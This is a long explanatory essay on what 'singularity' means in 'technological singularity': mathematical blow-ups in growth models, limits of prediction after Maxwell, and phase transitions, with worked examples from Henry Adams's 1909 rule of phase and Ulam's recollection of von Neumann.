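# What "singularity" means in "technological singularity": a mathematical blow-up, a limit of prediction, or a phase change

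## Three meanings of "singularity" and the growth curves behind them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or so far-reaching that human life cannot go on as before. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine better than any person at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in 1983 and 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a 2005 book, popularized the term "singularity", as the philosopher David Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity* (2010).

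These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature and found several of them in Vinge's 1993 essay alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, distinguished three schools of thought in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: accelerating change, the "event horizon" and the intelligence explosion. The intelligence explosion and self-improving technology, both among Sandberg's nine meanings, are causes. The main candidates for the event they would bring about are a quantity that becomes infinite (a blow-up), a point past which people today cannot foresee events (a prediction limit), and a change from one set of rules to another (a phase change).

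### What each reading claims

In the blow-up sense, the singularity is a date at which some quantity, such as economic output or computer speed, becomes infinite. Anyone who claims this has to name the quantity and the curve, and the claim fails if growth is only exponential or slows before the date. Taken literally, the claim is almost certainly false. Chalmers points out that the known laws of physics, or just a finite supply of energy, rule it out, and Sandberg remarks of infinite progress that "few, if any, hold this to be plausible". The weaker claim worth testing is that the quantity follows such a curve for a long time, until something outside the model stops it.

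Calling the singularity a prediction limit is a claim about forecasters. It would be false if earlier forecasts of what follows the singularity turned out to be much better than guesses. The claim also has to specify what can't be predicted, since someone might foresee the energy use of a future economy and have no idea who governs it.

In the phase-change sense, the singularity is the point where old regularities stop holding and new ones replace them, as when ice melts and begins to flow. This reading would be false if the old regularities, such as the growth rate or the link between wages and output, still held afterwards.

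Each claim can be true without the others. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly set a price by one fixed rule. For some supply and demand curves, a small error about today's price grows exponentially and forecasts soon become worthless, although no price is infinite and the rule never changes. Melting ice undergoes a phase change that anyone with a thermometer can foresee. An idealised ball that loses the same fraction of its energy at every bounce is an example of a blow-up alone. The time between bounces keeps shrinking, and infinitely many bounces fit into a finite time, after which the ball lies still. The number of bounces per second blows up, but the same mechanics describes the ball throughout and the outcome is predictable.

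Statements like those made in 2026 that the singularity has begun are hard to assess until the speaker says which meaning they intend. Such a statement makes sense if the singularity is a phase change, but not if it is a date on which growth becomes infinite.

### From straight lines to blow-ups

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, but it can still produce a dramatic event. Sandberg shows this with a model in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises linearly from far below. For years nothing seems to happen, and then the machines pass the narrow human range and keep improving at the same rate.

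Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is fixed. At a steady 3% a year, a quantity doubles about every 23 years and is finite on every date. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is the simplest superexponential kind that ends in a blow-up. It has the form C/(T − t), where t is time, C is a constant and T is the date of the blow-up. With C and T both equal to 1, the quantity is 10 when t is 0.9, 100 when t is 0.99, and undefined when t is 1.

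Writers on the subject often conflate exponential and hyperbolic growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of technological forecasting, describes the singularity as the point where exponential progress "approaches something resembling a vertical limit". An exponential curve has no vertical limit, although on an ordinary chart it always seems about to go vertical at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh makes this his first "quibble", arguing that many proponents of the technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity.

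One equation covers both cases:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

Here x is the quantity, a sets the initial pace, and e (a constant, not the base of natural logarithms) measures how strongly the growth rate depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^e. If e is zero, the growth rate stays at a, so growth is exponential. If e is positive, the growth rate rises as x rises.

To solve the equation for positive e, follow x^(−e) instead of x. This shrinks as x grows, and it shrinks along a straight line:

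x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − e·a·t

where x0 is the starting value. A falling straight line reaches zero, and when x^(−e) reaches zero, x is infinite. That happens at

t = 1/(e·a·x0^e)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones derive the same blow-up date, with a set to 1, for the stock of ideas in an economy. In their model, the feedback becomes strong enough for a blow-up once AI has replaced people in every research task, because new ideas raise output, some output is invested in more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. If some tasks still require people, the scarcity of human labour limits growth and prevents the blow-up. That result depends on how easily machines can substitute for people. If the model assumes easier substitution, automating a large enough fraction of tasks is sufficient for a blow-up.

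If growth starts at 3% a year (a = 0.03) from an initial value of 1, the blow-up comes after about 67 years when e = 0.5, which is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), and after about 333 years when e = 0.1.

| Year | e = 0 (exponential) | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 1.86 | 2.04 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 100 |
| 66 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 8,100 | 10 billion | no value |

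In the row for year 20, the curve that never blows up and the curve that blows up in year 333 differ by about 2%. That is less than the error in most historical statistics, so a forecaster would struggle to tell the curves apart. Yet any value of e above zero, however small, produces an infinity. The data that would distinguish the curves come late, and a small change in the value of e estimated from early data greatly changes the predicted date of the blow-up.

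### When shrinking doubling times add up to a date

There is a way to see the blow-up without calculus. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, start with a population of two that grows at 2% a year, which takes 34.65 years to double. They then let the growth rate itself double each time the population doubles. The second doubling takes 17.3 years, the one after that 8.7, then 4.3, and so on. The total is

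34.65 + 17.3 + 8.7 + 4.3 + ... = 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 34.65 × 2 = 69.3 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years because each takes half as long as the one before. In the same way, the arrow in Zeno's puzzle covers half the remaining distance at every step and still arrives. The population in this example is still only 1,024 about seven weeks before it becomes infinite.

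Sornette and Cauwels hold the growth rate constant within each doubling. If the rate instead rises smoothly, in proportion to the population, the growth law applies with e = 1 and the blow-up comes sooner, after 50 years. For other values of e, each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. With e = 0.1, each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, which is still enough to produce a blow-up in finite time.

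Arguments about AI have used the same series, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which has a finite sum. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later disowned. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Walsh uses the series to argue the opposite. If each generation of machines improves on the last by only half as much as the previous improvement, infinitely many improvements can still leave the machines no more than twice as intelligent as they were at the start. The series produces an explosion if the time each step takes is halving, but a ceiling if the gain from each step is halving.

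A shrinking doubling time leads to a blow-up only if the doubling times have a finite sum. A constant percentage cut at each doubling guarantees this, but shrinkage alone does not. Take x = exp(t²), where t is time. Starting from t = 0, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, the second 0.34, the third 0.26 and the hundredth 0.04. The doubling time falls towards zero, so the growth is superexponential, but x is finite for every t. The doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to stay bounded, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number.

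A small change in a growth law can determine whether growth stays finite or blows up. Sandberg works through laws in which the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of x, a very weak feedback. If the growth rate is 1 + log x, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This is a double exponential, which is always finite. If the growth rate is 1 + (log x)², the solution is exp(tan t), which blows up when t reaches π/2, or about 1.57. It is hard to imagine a historical record good enough to tell these two laws apart. Kurzweil, in a discussion that Sandberg reports, thought that data might justify a double exponential. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed too unlikely, which was a judgement about what is possible rather than a conclusion from measurements.

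Aghion and colleagues call it a "Type I" growth explosion when growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, lists both among the outcomes that standard growth models allow, along with a one-time rise in the growth rate and a fall in it. Two people who predict a date for the singularity may therefore expect different things to happen on it. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge's forecast as Type II and Kurzweil's date of about 2045 as the start of Type I growth.

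### What an infinity in the equations is worth

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The paper prefers the strong definition because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold, so there is no need to argue about which threshold counts. This makes the definition precise, but the event it describes will almost certainly never happen in full.

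A better defence treats the infinity as a sign that the model breaks down. For Sornette and Cauwels, a singularity is a point where the equations no longer have a solution, and the real system must change at or slightly before that date. Their example is a dripping tap. The neck of water that holds the drop thins faster and faster, and the equations for the thinning end in a finite-time singularity. This blow-up marks a change of regime in the real system, when the drop falls. Sandberg similarly argues that a growth model with a blow-up may still describe the present accurately, so economists who reject it only because infinite knowledge is impossible may be discarding a model that fits well.

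*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives the date less weight. Versions of such models that advance in steps can forecast growth beyond the supposed singularity, so the date has little connection to any real limit. A model that calculates the growth law once a year, adding a·x^(1+e) to x each time, produces enormous but finite values. The infinity arises only because the continuous equation lets growth feed back on itself with no delay, and real research and investment always take some time.

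The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale. Walsh's other quibble is that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures the logarithm of intelligence instead. Taking the logarithm does not remove a blow-up, since the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) is still infinite at t = 1. But replacing x with 1 − 1/x does, turning the same hyperbola into a straight line that reaches 1 at t = 1. For population this is only a trick, because people come in whole numbers and counting them fixes the scale. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a forecast that it will blow up depends partly on the forecaster's choice of scale.

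### Singular without being infinite

In mathematics, a function is singular wherever it is undefined or stops being well behaved. Going to infinity, the only case discussed so far, is one way this can happen. The graph of the absolute value of t is a V, and the tip is a singularity because the curve has no single slope there, although the function equals zero. A jump is also a singularity. The price of posting a parcel, as a function of its weight, jumps at the limit of each weight band but is never infinite. Other kinds include the "essential singularity" of Ulam's phrase, near which a function does not settle on any value, finite or infinite.

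This weakens the common objection that a technological singularity must be unphysical because nothing physical becomes infinite. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) finds three features in all careful accounts of the singularity: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity, the last meaning a turning point in human history. A discontinuity does not require any quantity to become infinite. The same work traces the word to black holes rather than to mathematics, but the two are less distinct than this suggests, because general relativity's equations give infinite curvature at the centre of a black hole. Freezing water is a clearer example. Its density drops by about 8% at a single temperature, and every quantity involved stays finite except the slope of the graph of density against temperature. That jump is a singularity in the mathematical sense and also a phase change.

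## Maxwell's singular points and Henry Adams's phases of history, 1873 to 1909

On 11 February 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave a paper on free will to the Eranus Club, a discussion society in Cambridge. He applied the word "singularity" to human affairs as well as physics, and nothing he applied it to was infinite. The paper was about determinism, the view that earlier conditions fix every event. Its argument, in Information Philosopher's *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, rests on a distinction between stable and unstable systems.

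In a stable system, a small error about the present causes only a small error about the future, which is why astronomers can predict the planets. In an unstable system, a difference too small to measure can change the outcome entirely. Maxwell did not deny that the same causes always have the same effects, but he thought this of little use in a world where the same causes never recur exactly. Forecasters need similar causes to have similar effects, which is not true near an unstable state.

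Maxwell's example from physics is a crystal that splits light into two rays. In almost every direction, tilting the light slightly inside the crystal tilts the emerging ray slightly. Close to two directions, the ray-axes, a slight tilt swings the emerging ray a long way. Maxwell attributed this to "a singularity in the properties of the ray-axis" and expected more complex systems to have far more singularities. His other examples were a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that sets a forest alight and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". In each case, energy stays stored until the system reaches a certain configuration, and the push that takes it there can be tiny compared with the energy released.

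Suppose a ball sits near the top of a ridge, and its distance from the top doubles every second. A one-millimetre error in its starting position grows to about a metre after ten seconds. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten seconds. If the possible starting positions include both sides of the ridge, nobody can say which valley the ball will end up in. As in the price model Sandberg describes, prediction is limited here without a blow-up.

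A Princeton University page of excerpts, Maxwell's *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, credits him with the essential ideas of chaos theory. But in a chaotic system small errors grow from almost any starting state, whereas Maxwell held that singular points are isolated and make up a negligible part of life. Between these points, he thought, people could use statistics to predict crowds, and could predict most of what individuals of settled character do. He also noticed that people can manage an unstable thing without forecasting it. The chemists of his day looked for a kind of gun-cotton, an explosive, that had never yet gone off by itself, rather than trying to work out when it would.

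In an 1879 letter to Francis Galton, which Information Philosopher also reprints, Maxwell discussed a more radical failure of prediction. The French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq had tried to make room for free will with "singular solutions", cases in which the equations of motion do not determine what happens next. The growth equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+e) has such a case when e is −0.5. If a = 2, x can stay at zero forever, or stay at zero until any date c and then grow as (t − c)². Both satisfy the equation at every moment. Perfect measurement would let someone predict the fall of a balanced rock, but not when x will start to grow, because the equation allows any value of c.

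### What happens when water freezes

Maxwell relied on averages to predict how crowds behave. But in a phase transition the average can change abruptly, because the parts of the system influence one another.

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control variable is the condition that drives the change, such as temperature. The order parameter measures which state the system is in. For a magnet, it is the magnetization, the extent to which the atoms, each a tiny magnet, point the same way. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. Iron, for example, loses its magnetization gradually as it warms and has none left at about 770 °C. In a first-order transition, such as melting or boiling, the order parameter jumps.

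A jump at one temperature can be slow. A gram of ice at 0 °C absorbs about 334 joules as it melts, without getting warmer. This latent heat would be enough to warm the resulting water to about 80 °C. Ice and water coexist at the same temperature until all the ice has melted. Similarly, a lake can take weeks to freeze over because it has to give up the latent heat.

Water can also stay liquid below 0 °C, and small, clean droplets can do so almost down to −40 °C. This supercooled water is metastable, meaning that ice would be more stable but the liquid cannot freeze until a large enough seed, or nucleus, of ice forms. Molecules cluster into the pattern of ice by chance. A cluster's surface raises its energy in proportion to the square of its radius, while its volume lowers it in proportion to the cube. Small clusters therefore dissolve, and only those above a critical radius grow. Further cooling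 reduces the critical radius, which makes a large enough nucleus more likely, and a speck of dust can also start the freezing. Supercooled water is in one of Maxwell's singular states because it has stored energy that a trigger of no fixed size can release.

If the water freezes at −10 °C and someone then warms it, the ice melts at 0 °C. Between those two temperatures, whether the water is liquid or ice depends on its past as well as its temperature. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

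Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, use one equation from physics for both kinds of transition. With convenient constants it is

F = m⁴ + 2T·m² − h·m

Here m is the magnetization, T is the temperature measured from the threshold, and h is an external magnetic field that pushes m upwards. F is the free energy, which a system in equilibrium minimizes. We can picture F as a landscape in which the system rolls towards the bottom of a valley.

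With no outside field, the landscape above the threshold has a single valley at m = 0. Below the threshold it has two, at √(−T) and −√(−T), and the magnet enters one of them at random. At T = −0.01 the magnetization is 0.1 or −0.1, and at T = −0.04 it is 0.2 or −0.2. In this continuous transition the magnetization never jumps, but its graph has a corner at T = 0, so it is singular there.

We can instead hold T at −1 and raise the field h. The valleys are equally deep at h = 0, and the positive one is deeper for h above zero, so the equilibrium state jumps from −1 to +1 as h passes zero. But a magnet already in the negative valley must cross a barrier to reach the positive one.

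| Field h | Bottom of the old valley | Height of the barrier | Recovery time after a small push (h = 0 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.11 | 2.19 | 0.75 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −0.84 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | −0.65 | 0.004 | 7.3 |
| 1.54 | −0.58 | 0 | infinite |

At h = 1.54, which physicists call the spinodal point, the old valley disappears and the magnetization has to move to about 1.15. If the field then falls, the magnet stays in the positive valley until h reaches −1.54.

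### Why a jump may come without warning

The last column of the table shows critical slowing down. As a valley flattens, the force that returns the system to the bottom weakens and recovery takes longer. Observers who cannot push a system can still watch how it responds to chance shocks. If half of any deviation survives from one month to the next, the variance of the deviations is 1.33 times the variance of a single month's shock. If nine-tenths survives, it is 5.3 times the variance of a single month's shock, and each month resembles the previous one more closely. Researchers have therefore proposed rising variance and rising month-to-month correlation as warning signs for lakes, fisheries, climate and financial markets.

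In theory, slowing down reliably precedes a continuous transition, but it may never appear before a first-order jump. In the table, nothing happens to the recovery time at h = 0, where the other state becomes more stable. Hagstrom and Levin explain that the shape of the occupied valley does not change there, so nothing in the system's behaviour shows that it has reached the transition point. A large shock may carry the magnet over the barrier soon afterwards, when recovery has barely slowed. The slowing becomes obvious only if the shocks are weak enough for the magnet to stay in its original state until close to h = 1.54. Hagstrom and Levin propose this spinodal point as a model for sudden social and economic collapses, although they acknowledge that in ordinary materials heat usually knocks the system over the barrier before it gets there.

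Even where slowing occurs, it may come too late to be useful. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the threshold, when the system is also more likely to leave its current state by chance. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists false alarms, including warnings that no collapse followed and cases where correlated noise looked like slowing.

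*Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) reports the most encouraging result for forecasters. It trained neural networks to detect signs of a coming transition, using simulations of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbours. Networks trained on first-order transitions did about as well as those trained on continuous ones, both on new Ising data and on other models. So there may be detectable signs before even a first-order jump. But the networks learned from many simulated runs of a known kind of transition, and forecasters have only one human history to learn from.

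Speed can also cause a transition. In rate-induced tipping, a system fails to adapt to a fast change that it could have handled if the change had come slowly. A society might cope with any level of automation if it had a century to adjust, but break down if it had only five years. Warning signs may work better for this kind of transition. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cites a simple model in which variance and correlation rose before the system came closest to its critical rate. The paper also reports that the value of such signals is still in dispute for jumps caused by chance alone, where the system approaches no threshold.

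### Only an infinite system has a sharp transition

A phase transition does not require infinite output or intelligence, but in the strict sense it requires a system with infinitely many parts. As Hagstrom and Levin explain, the equilibrium averages of a finite system change smoothly with temperature or field. Jumps and corners in these averages appear only in the limit of infinite size.

If N atomic magnets always point the same way, their average magnetization, in suitable units, is tanh(N·h), where h is the magnetic field and tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. With ten magnets, the average goes from −0.76 to 0.76 as the field goes from −0.1 to 0.1. With a million magnets, the same change happens between −0.000001 and 0.000001. A glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so no thermometer could distinguish its phase changes from perfectly abrupt ones.

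How sharp a transition in society could be therefore depends on what counts as a part. There are about eight billion people, but only around two hundred states and a handful of companies building the most advanced AI. A transition among a few large actors could still be abrupt, just as ten magnets locked together flip all at once. The magnets' average over time changes smoothly with the field because they flip back and forth, and the field only changes the share of time they spend in each state. A small system near its threshold may enter the new state, fall back and enter it again, in which case historians could not agree on when the transition happened.

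### What a society could know in advance

If the technological singularity is a change of one of these kinds, what people can know beforehand depends on which one.

| Kind of change | Date | Warning signs | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell's singular point | Unknown if the trigger is too small to see | The instability may be visible, but not the trigger | The possible outcomes may be clear, but not which one |
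| Continuous transition | Predictable from the threshold and the trend of the control variable | Slower recovery, larger swings | Close to the old one at first |
| First-order jump set off by chance | A range of dates at best | Often none | Far from the old one |
| First-order jump at the spinodal point | Predictable if the spinodal point is known | Slower recovery, perhaps late | Far from the old one |

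A first-order transition in a society would be long and patchy. As with latent heat, a country might spend years reorganizing its firms and schools while the usual measure of progress hardly moved. Old and new phases would coexist, with some regions or industries following the new rules while others kept the old ones. Hysteresis would make the change hard to undo, since removing its cause would not bring back the earlier state.

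The last column of the table is the most awkward for forecasters. Small fluctuations in the old valley reveal its curvature, but not where the next valley lies or how deep it is. Physicists can predict what freezing water will become because they have seen ice. A society going through a transition for the first time has no earlier example, so forecasters would need a theory that covers both states.

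It would also need a control variable and an order parameter that someone can measure. The American historian Henry Adams tried to supply both of these a century before writers proposed calling the singularity a phase change.

### Adams's rule of phase

Adams dated his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" 1 January 1909. It appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, with an introduction by his brother Brooks. The title refers to a rule that the Yale physicist Willard Gibbs published in the 1870s. In modern notation it is

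F = C − P + 2

where C is the number of independent substances, P is the number of phases present together, and F (no longer the free energy) is the number of conditions that can vary without removing a phase. For liquid water alone, F is 2, so temperature and pressure can both vary. For water boiling in contact with its steam, F is 1, and choosing the pressure fixes the temperature. Ice, water and steam together give 0, and they coexist at only one temperature and pressure.

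Adams treated human thought as a single substance that passes through phases as water does. He kept volume as a variable but replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull that nature's forces exert on the mind, and temperature with "acceleration". In his scheme, a change in the direction of thought marks a new phase. He believed that only one such change was undisputed, the break between medieval religion and modern science, which came sometime from 1500 to 1700. He dated it to 1600 and took the years from 1600 to 1900 as the Mechanical Phase.

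He then looked for a law of acceleration. He first tried a comet falling towards the sun as a model, but it speeds up too slowly. He wrote that, by any measure known to science, the force at society's command had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold increase. So he turned to a "law of squares", which he took from electricity, and made the average motion of each phase the square of the one before. With illustrative values of 6, 36 and 1,296, the next phase would be about 1.7 million, which he thought equivalent to "a straight line to infinity".

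Each phase lasts, in years, the square root of the length of the previous one. The phase from 1600 to 1900 lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase before it would have lasted 90,000, the square of 300. The Electric Phase after 1900 lasts √300 years, which Adams rounds to about 17.5, and ends in 1917. The Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists believed carried light, then lasts √17.5, or about four years, and brings thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

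The essay mixes all three later meanings of "singularity": a curve that runs off towards infinity, a series of phase changes, and an argument about the limits of foresight. Adams imagined an ape a hundred thousand years ago trying to foresee the next phase. The ape would have wanted to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, but could not have wished to become a mathematician. Adams was just as unsure what would follow 1921. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces", with consequences as surprising as the change of water to vapour.

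It is unclear how seriously Adams meant any of this. He offered his calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing". According to Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, critics have not received the rule well, and some doubt that Adams intended the book to be taken seriously. Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, describes a similar dispute over Adams's 1910 essay on history and the loss of usable energy. The historian William Jordy accused Adams of distorting and simplifying science out of ignorance, while a few others thought he was deliberately pushing scientific determinism to an absurd conclusion. Adams did have access to expert advice, though. Brooks Adams's introduction mentions a consultation with the physicist Henry Bumstead, who had studied thermodynamics under Gibbs, according to the National Academy of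 Sciences' online memoir of Bumstead (2024). Even if Adams was joking, his rule can be tested because it gives dates.

### Testing the square roots

Adams could not get those dates from Gibbs's rule, because it has no time variable. Water kept at 20 °C stays liquid indefinitely. Adams conceded that Gibbs's "Phase was not the Phase of History", but the mismatch goes beyond vocabulary. When critics said that religious, metaphysical and scientific thought have always existed side by side, he replied that three phases always coexist in equilibrium. But for one substance in three phases, F is zero, so neither attraction nor acceleration, which are supposed to drive history forward, could change without removing a phase.

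Adams's evidence also does not support the law of squares. Ten doublings in a century, if they were evenly spaced, are exponential growth at about 7% a year. The 90,000 years of the Religious Phase are not evidence for the rule, because Adams used the rule to calculate them. The rule would also make the preceding phase of animal instinct last 90,000², or 8.1 billion, years, which is longer than the Earth has existed.

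The final date depends almost entirely on when the Mechanical Phase ended, and Adams was unsure about that. He thought a physicist might put the end at about 1870, when the dynamo came into use. The next two phases would then last 16.4 and 4.1 years, and thought would have reached its limit in 1890, nearly two decades before he wrote. He also considered adding a hundred years to the Mechanical Phase. It then lasts 400 years and ends in 2000, the Electric Phase lasts 20 years and the Ethereal Phase 4.5, which gives the middle of 2024, or "about 2025" in Adams's rounding. He called the effect of the extra century on the last term negligible. It hardly changes the length of the last phase, but it moves the end of that phase by 103 years. The date 2025 is close to the current surge in AI, but it comes from adding about 25 years to a guessed 2000.

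Adams's rule doesn't lead to a singularity. He stopped after two square roots, but the rule can be applied indefinitely. Continuing from 4.2 years, the phases would last 2.0, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05 years. Taking a square root halves the logarithm of a number, so the logarithm tends to 0 and the length of a phase tends to 1 year. The phases therefore never converge on a date. From the late 1920s onwards, a new one would begin roughly every year, for ever.

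That one-year floor has no historical meaning because it comes from measuring time in years, and the square root of a duration depends on the unit.

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the Ethereal Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |
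| Millennia | 548 years | 740 years | 3187 |

Measured in months, 300 years is 3,600, and its square root is 60 months, or five years. The limit of thought then falls in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Measured in millennia, 300 years is 0.3, whose square root is larger than 0.3, so history slows down, with each phase longer than the last.

A consistent version of the rule would make each phase √(u·L) long, where L is the length of the previous phase and u is a fixed length of time. Adams in effect set u to one year, the Earth's orbital period, and gave no reason why human thought should depend on it. A rule that divides each phase by a fixed number needs no such constant. If every phase were a tenth as long as the one before, the phases after a 300-year one would add up to 33 years and 4 months, whatever unit they were measured in. That rule does produce a singularity, in the same way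 as the shrinking doubling times of Sornette and Cauwels.

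## Ulam's "essential singularity" of 1958, taken literally

Nearly fifty years after Adams's essay, Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* about John von Neumann, who had died in February 1957. Von Neumann had helped to create game theory and the modern computer, and had been Ulam's friend for 25 years. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

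Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not return to it in the rest of the article, which is 49 pages long including the bibliography. He put von Neumann's exact words in quotation marks elsewhere, including in the sentence just before, but not for this remark. The phrase that Vinge and others later traced to von Neumann may therefore be Ulam's own.

The sentence describes acceleration followed by an end to the familiar pattern of life, so on a plain reading it is closest to a phase change. It has no quantity that becomes infinite, no date and no thinking machine, and it isn't about forecasting. In the preceding sentence, von Neumann worries that people may stop caring about abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". But "essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics, and if Ulam meant it technically, he was making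 a more specific comparison.

### A technical term or an ordinary adjective

Ulam was writing for mathematicians, who would have known the term. He used a related one on the next page, where he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, using only its behaviour inside that region. Ulam thus compared forecasting to continuing a function, and the end of familiar life to a singularity, a point where continuation can fail. He thought von Neumann's forecasts before and during the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but von Neumann also expected another calamity almost immediately after the war, and none came.

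An early draft survives in the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Ulam sent it on 30 December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, saying he had written it in haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. The draft already has the sentence about the singularity exactly as published. Nearby phrases did change before publication: "analytic prolongation" became "analytic continuation", the usual English term, and "divination" of new truths became "intuition". So Ulam or an editor revised the wording of these pages and kept "essential singularity".

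However, Ulam often used "essential" to mean "important", as in the "essential result" of a paper on algebra and the "essential consequences" of a spherical design for the atomic bomb. The article also contains no growth law that would lead to a singularity. Ulam once told von Neumann he feared that technology and the physical sciences were growing in geometrical ratio while mathematics grew only in arithmetical progression. The first is exponential growth and the second is linear, and neither reaches infinity in a finite time.

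As a mathematician, Ulam very likely knew that "essential singularity" was a technical term. He probably meant it as a figure of speech that his colleagues would enjoy. It was a passing remark rather than a theory of history, so there is little reason to expect the mathematics to be right.

### Von Neumann's own account

Von Neumann's magazine article *Can we survive technology?* (1955), which Ulam cites, is better evidence of what he thought. In it, he predicted a crisis and explained its mechanism. Faster technology had mostly not made large undertakings quicker, because human habits and reaction times set their pace. Instead, people had used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time. States, firms and armies had grown, and this growth had absorbed the tensions that technology created.

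This could not go on, because the Earth has a fixed size. No place on it is more than about 20,000 kilometres from any other, and an aircraft flying at 830 kilometres an hour covers that distance in a day. At that speed the whole Earth is within a day's reach, and going faster only shortens the time people have to react. Von Neumann thought the limit was close and that its effects had appeared first in war, where even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might now be decisive before the other side could respond. In a later passage, which *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes, he attributed the crisis to rapid progress and to "certain critical relationships", because the effects of technology had become as large as the globe.

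He expected the crisis to grow until at least 1980 and said that "nobody can say" how it would end. In the excerpt in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he wrote that the social effects of new technology are "not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them are wrong. He was still mildly hopeful, because the human species had come through similar tests before.

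Von Neumann's argument contains two of the later meanings of "singularity", a change of regime and a limit on foresight, but not the mathematical blow-up. In a sense he argued the reverse of a blow-up, because his crisis comes from the Earth being finite and would still come, though later, if technology improved at a steady pace. In the language of phase transitions, the reach of technology is the control variable and the size of the Earth sets the threshold. The military instability he describes also resembles Maxwell's loosened rock.

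### Removable singularities, poles and essential singularities

The term "essential singularity" comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and corresponds to the point (x, y) on a plane. The ordinary numbers lie on one line, the real axis, and the multiples of i lie on another, the imaginary axis. If a function is smooth everywhere near a point except at the point itself, it can behave in only three ways near that point.

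The singularity is removable if a single value fills the gap. The function sin(z)/z has no value at z = 0, where it would be 0/0, but it is 0.998 at z = 0.1 and 0.99998 at z = 0.01. Defining it as 1 at zero removes the singularity.

The size of a function goes to infinity as z approaches a pole from any direction. The function 1/z² has a pole at zero, and multiplying it by z² leaves the constant 1. Multiplying by a high enough power of z removes any pole at zero in the same way.

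An essential singularity is whatever remains. The standard example is

exp(1/z) = 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + ...

The negative powers never end, so no single power of z can cancel them all. The function's behaviour near zero depends entirely on the direction of approach:

| Distance from zero | From the right | From the left | Along the imaginary axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.37 | size 1, after 0.16 of a turn |
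| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.000045 | size 1, after 1.6 turns |
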